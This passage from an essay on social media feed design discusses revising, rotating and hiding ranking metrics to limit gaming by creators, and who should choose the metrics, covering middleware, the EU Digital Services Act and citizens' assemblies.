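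### Revising, rotating and hiding metrics

A platform can also change its metrics before they do much damage. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the objective should contain the goods that would add most to welfare for the resources they use. In the table above, those are revenue and engagement quality at the start, but by the midpoint all four goods are equally valuable at the margin. The platform should then stop or revise the objective. This approach reliably improves welfare only if the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the feed slowly enough for people to react. If the optimiser could destroy diversity for almost no gain in revenue, the platform could stay safe only by switching it off at once.

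Rotating metrics has limited promise. Suppose an hour spent on pet posts earns 4 points for approval and none for "helped me understand", while an hour on fair political posts earns 1 and 2. If the platform alternates unpredictably between the two metrics, using each half the time, a creator can expect 2 points an hour from pets and 1.5 from politics. A simple average would give the same scores, so the creator still chooses pets. If the schedule is predictable, creators can switch with it. Rotation does make it less worthwhile to develop tricks that work on only one metric, but monthly changes would make it hard to measure effects that take months to appear.

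Secrecy makes precise manipulation harder. X publishes the code of Community Notes and its ratings, with a 48-hour delay. Selvam and colleagues used them to train a model that predicts, from a note's text alone, roughly where the algorithm will place it. Their simulated accounts used these predictions to choose ratings that would make them look left-wing or right-wing. Real manipulators could do the same, although X's rules forbid it. Publication also let the researchers test the weakness on real notes.

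Keeping a metric secret also gives limited protection against gaming, because creators only need to see which posts succeed. Facebook kept its point values internal, but political parties still noticed that attacks did well. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for outside researchers, who need much more information to tell whether a metric is biased or has drifted.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the metrics, the weights and delayed data, but keep some of the checks unpredictable, as X does with its requested ratings. The case for keeping weights secret is stronger for simple classifiers, which people can fool by changing a few words, but secrecy helps less if anyone can test a post and see how many people it reaches.

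### Who should choose the metrics

None of these rules determines how much time on the platform is worth giving up for less hostility. Epstein and colleagues ask whether a feed should follow the values of its designers, the average user or each individual. The choice has political consequences. In their data, the values that X's algorithm amplified correlated at −0.23 with Democrats' own values and −0.04 with Republicans'. A feed that matched the average user might still fit one party much better than the other.

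In 2020 a Stanford working group led by Francis Fukuyama proposed letting users choose independent software, called "middleware", to rank a platform's posts. Bluesky's third-party feeds already work this way. With many rankers in use, creators gain less by gaming any one of them. But most people may keep the default, and the Twitter survey suggests that those who choose may prefer a feed with fewer political opponents. Individual users also have too little reason to give up something they enjoy to reduce hostility between parties, because people who never change their settings benefit too.

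The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a more limited choice. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems, and the largest must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. The law does not require platforms to pursue bridging or any other prosocial goal.

Ovadya has proposed giving such decisions to assemblies of randomly selected people. In these assemblies, or mini-publics, Ovadya and Thorburn explain, members discuss an issue with the help of impartial facilitators, as they have done with abortion law in Ireland and climate policy in France. An assembly could decide how much engagement a platform should give up, or whether minority groups should have a veto over diverse approval. It would need the results of held-out surveys to do this well, because members cannot settle by voting whether approval from both sides makes people understand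 each other better.
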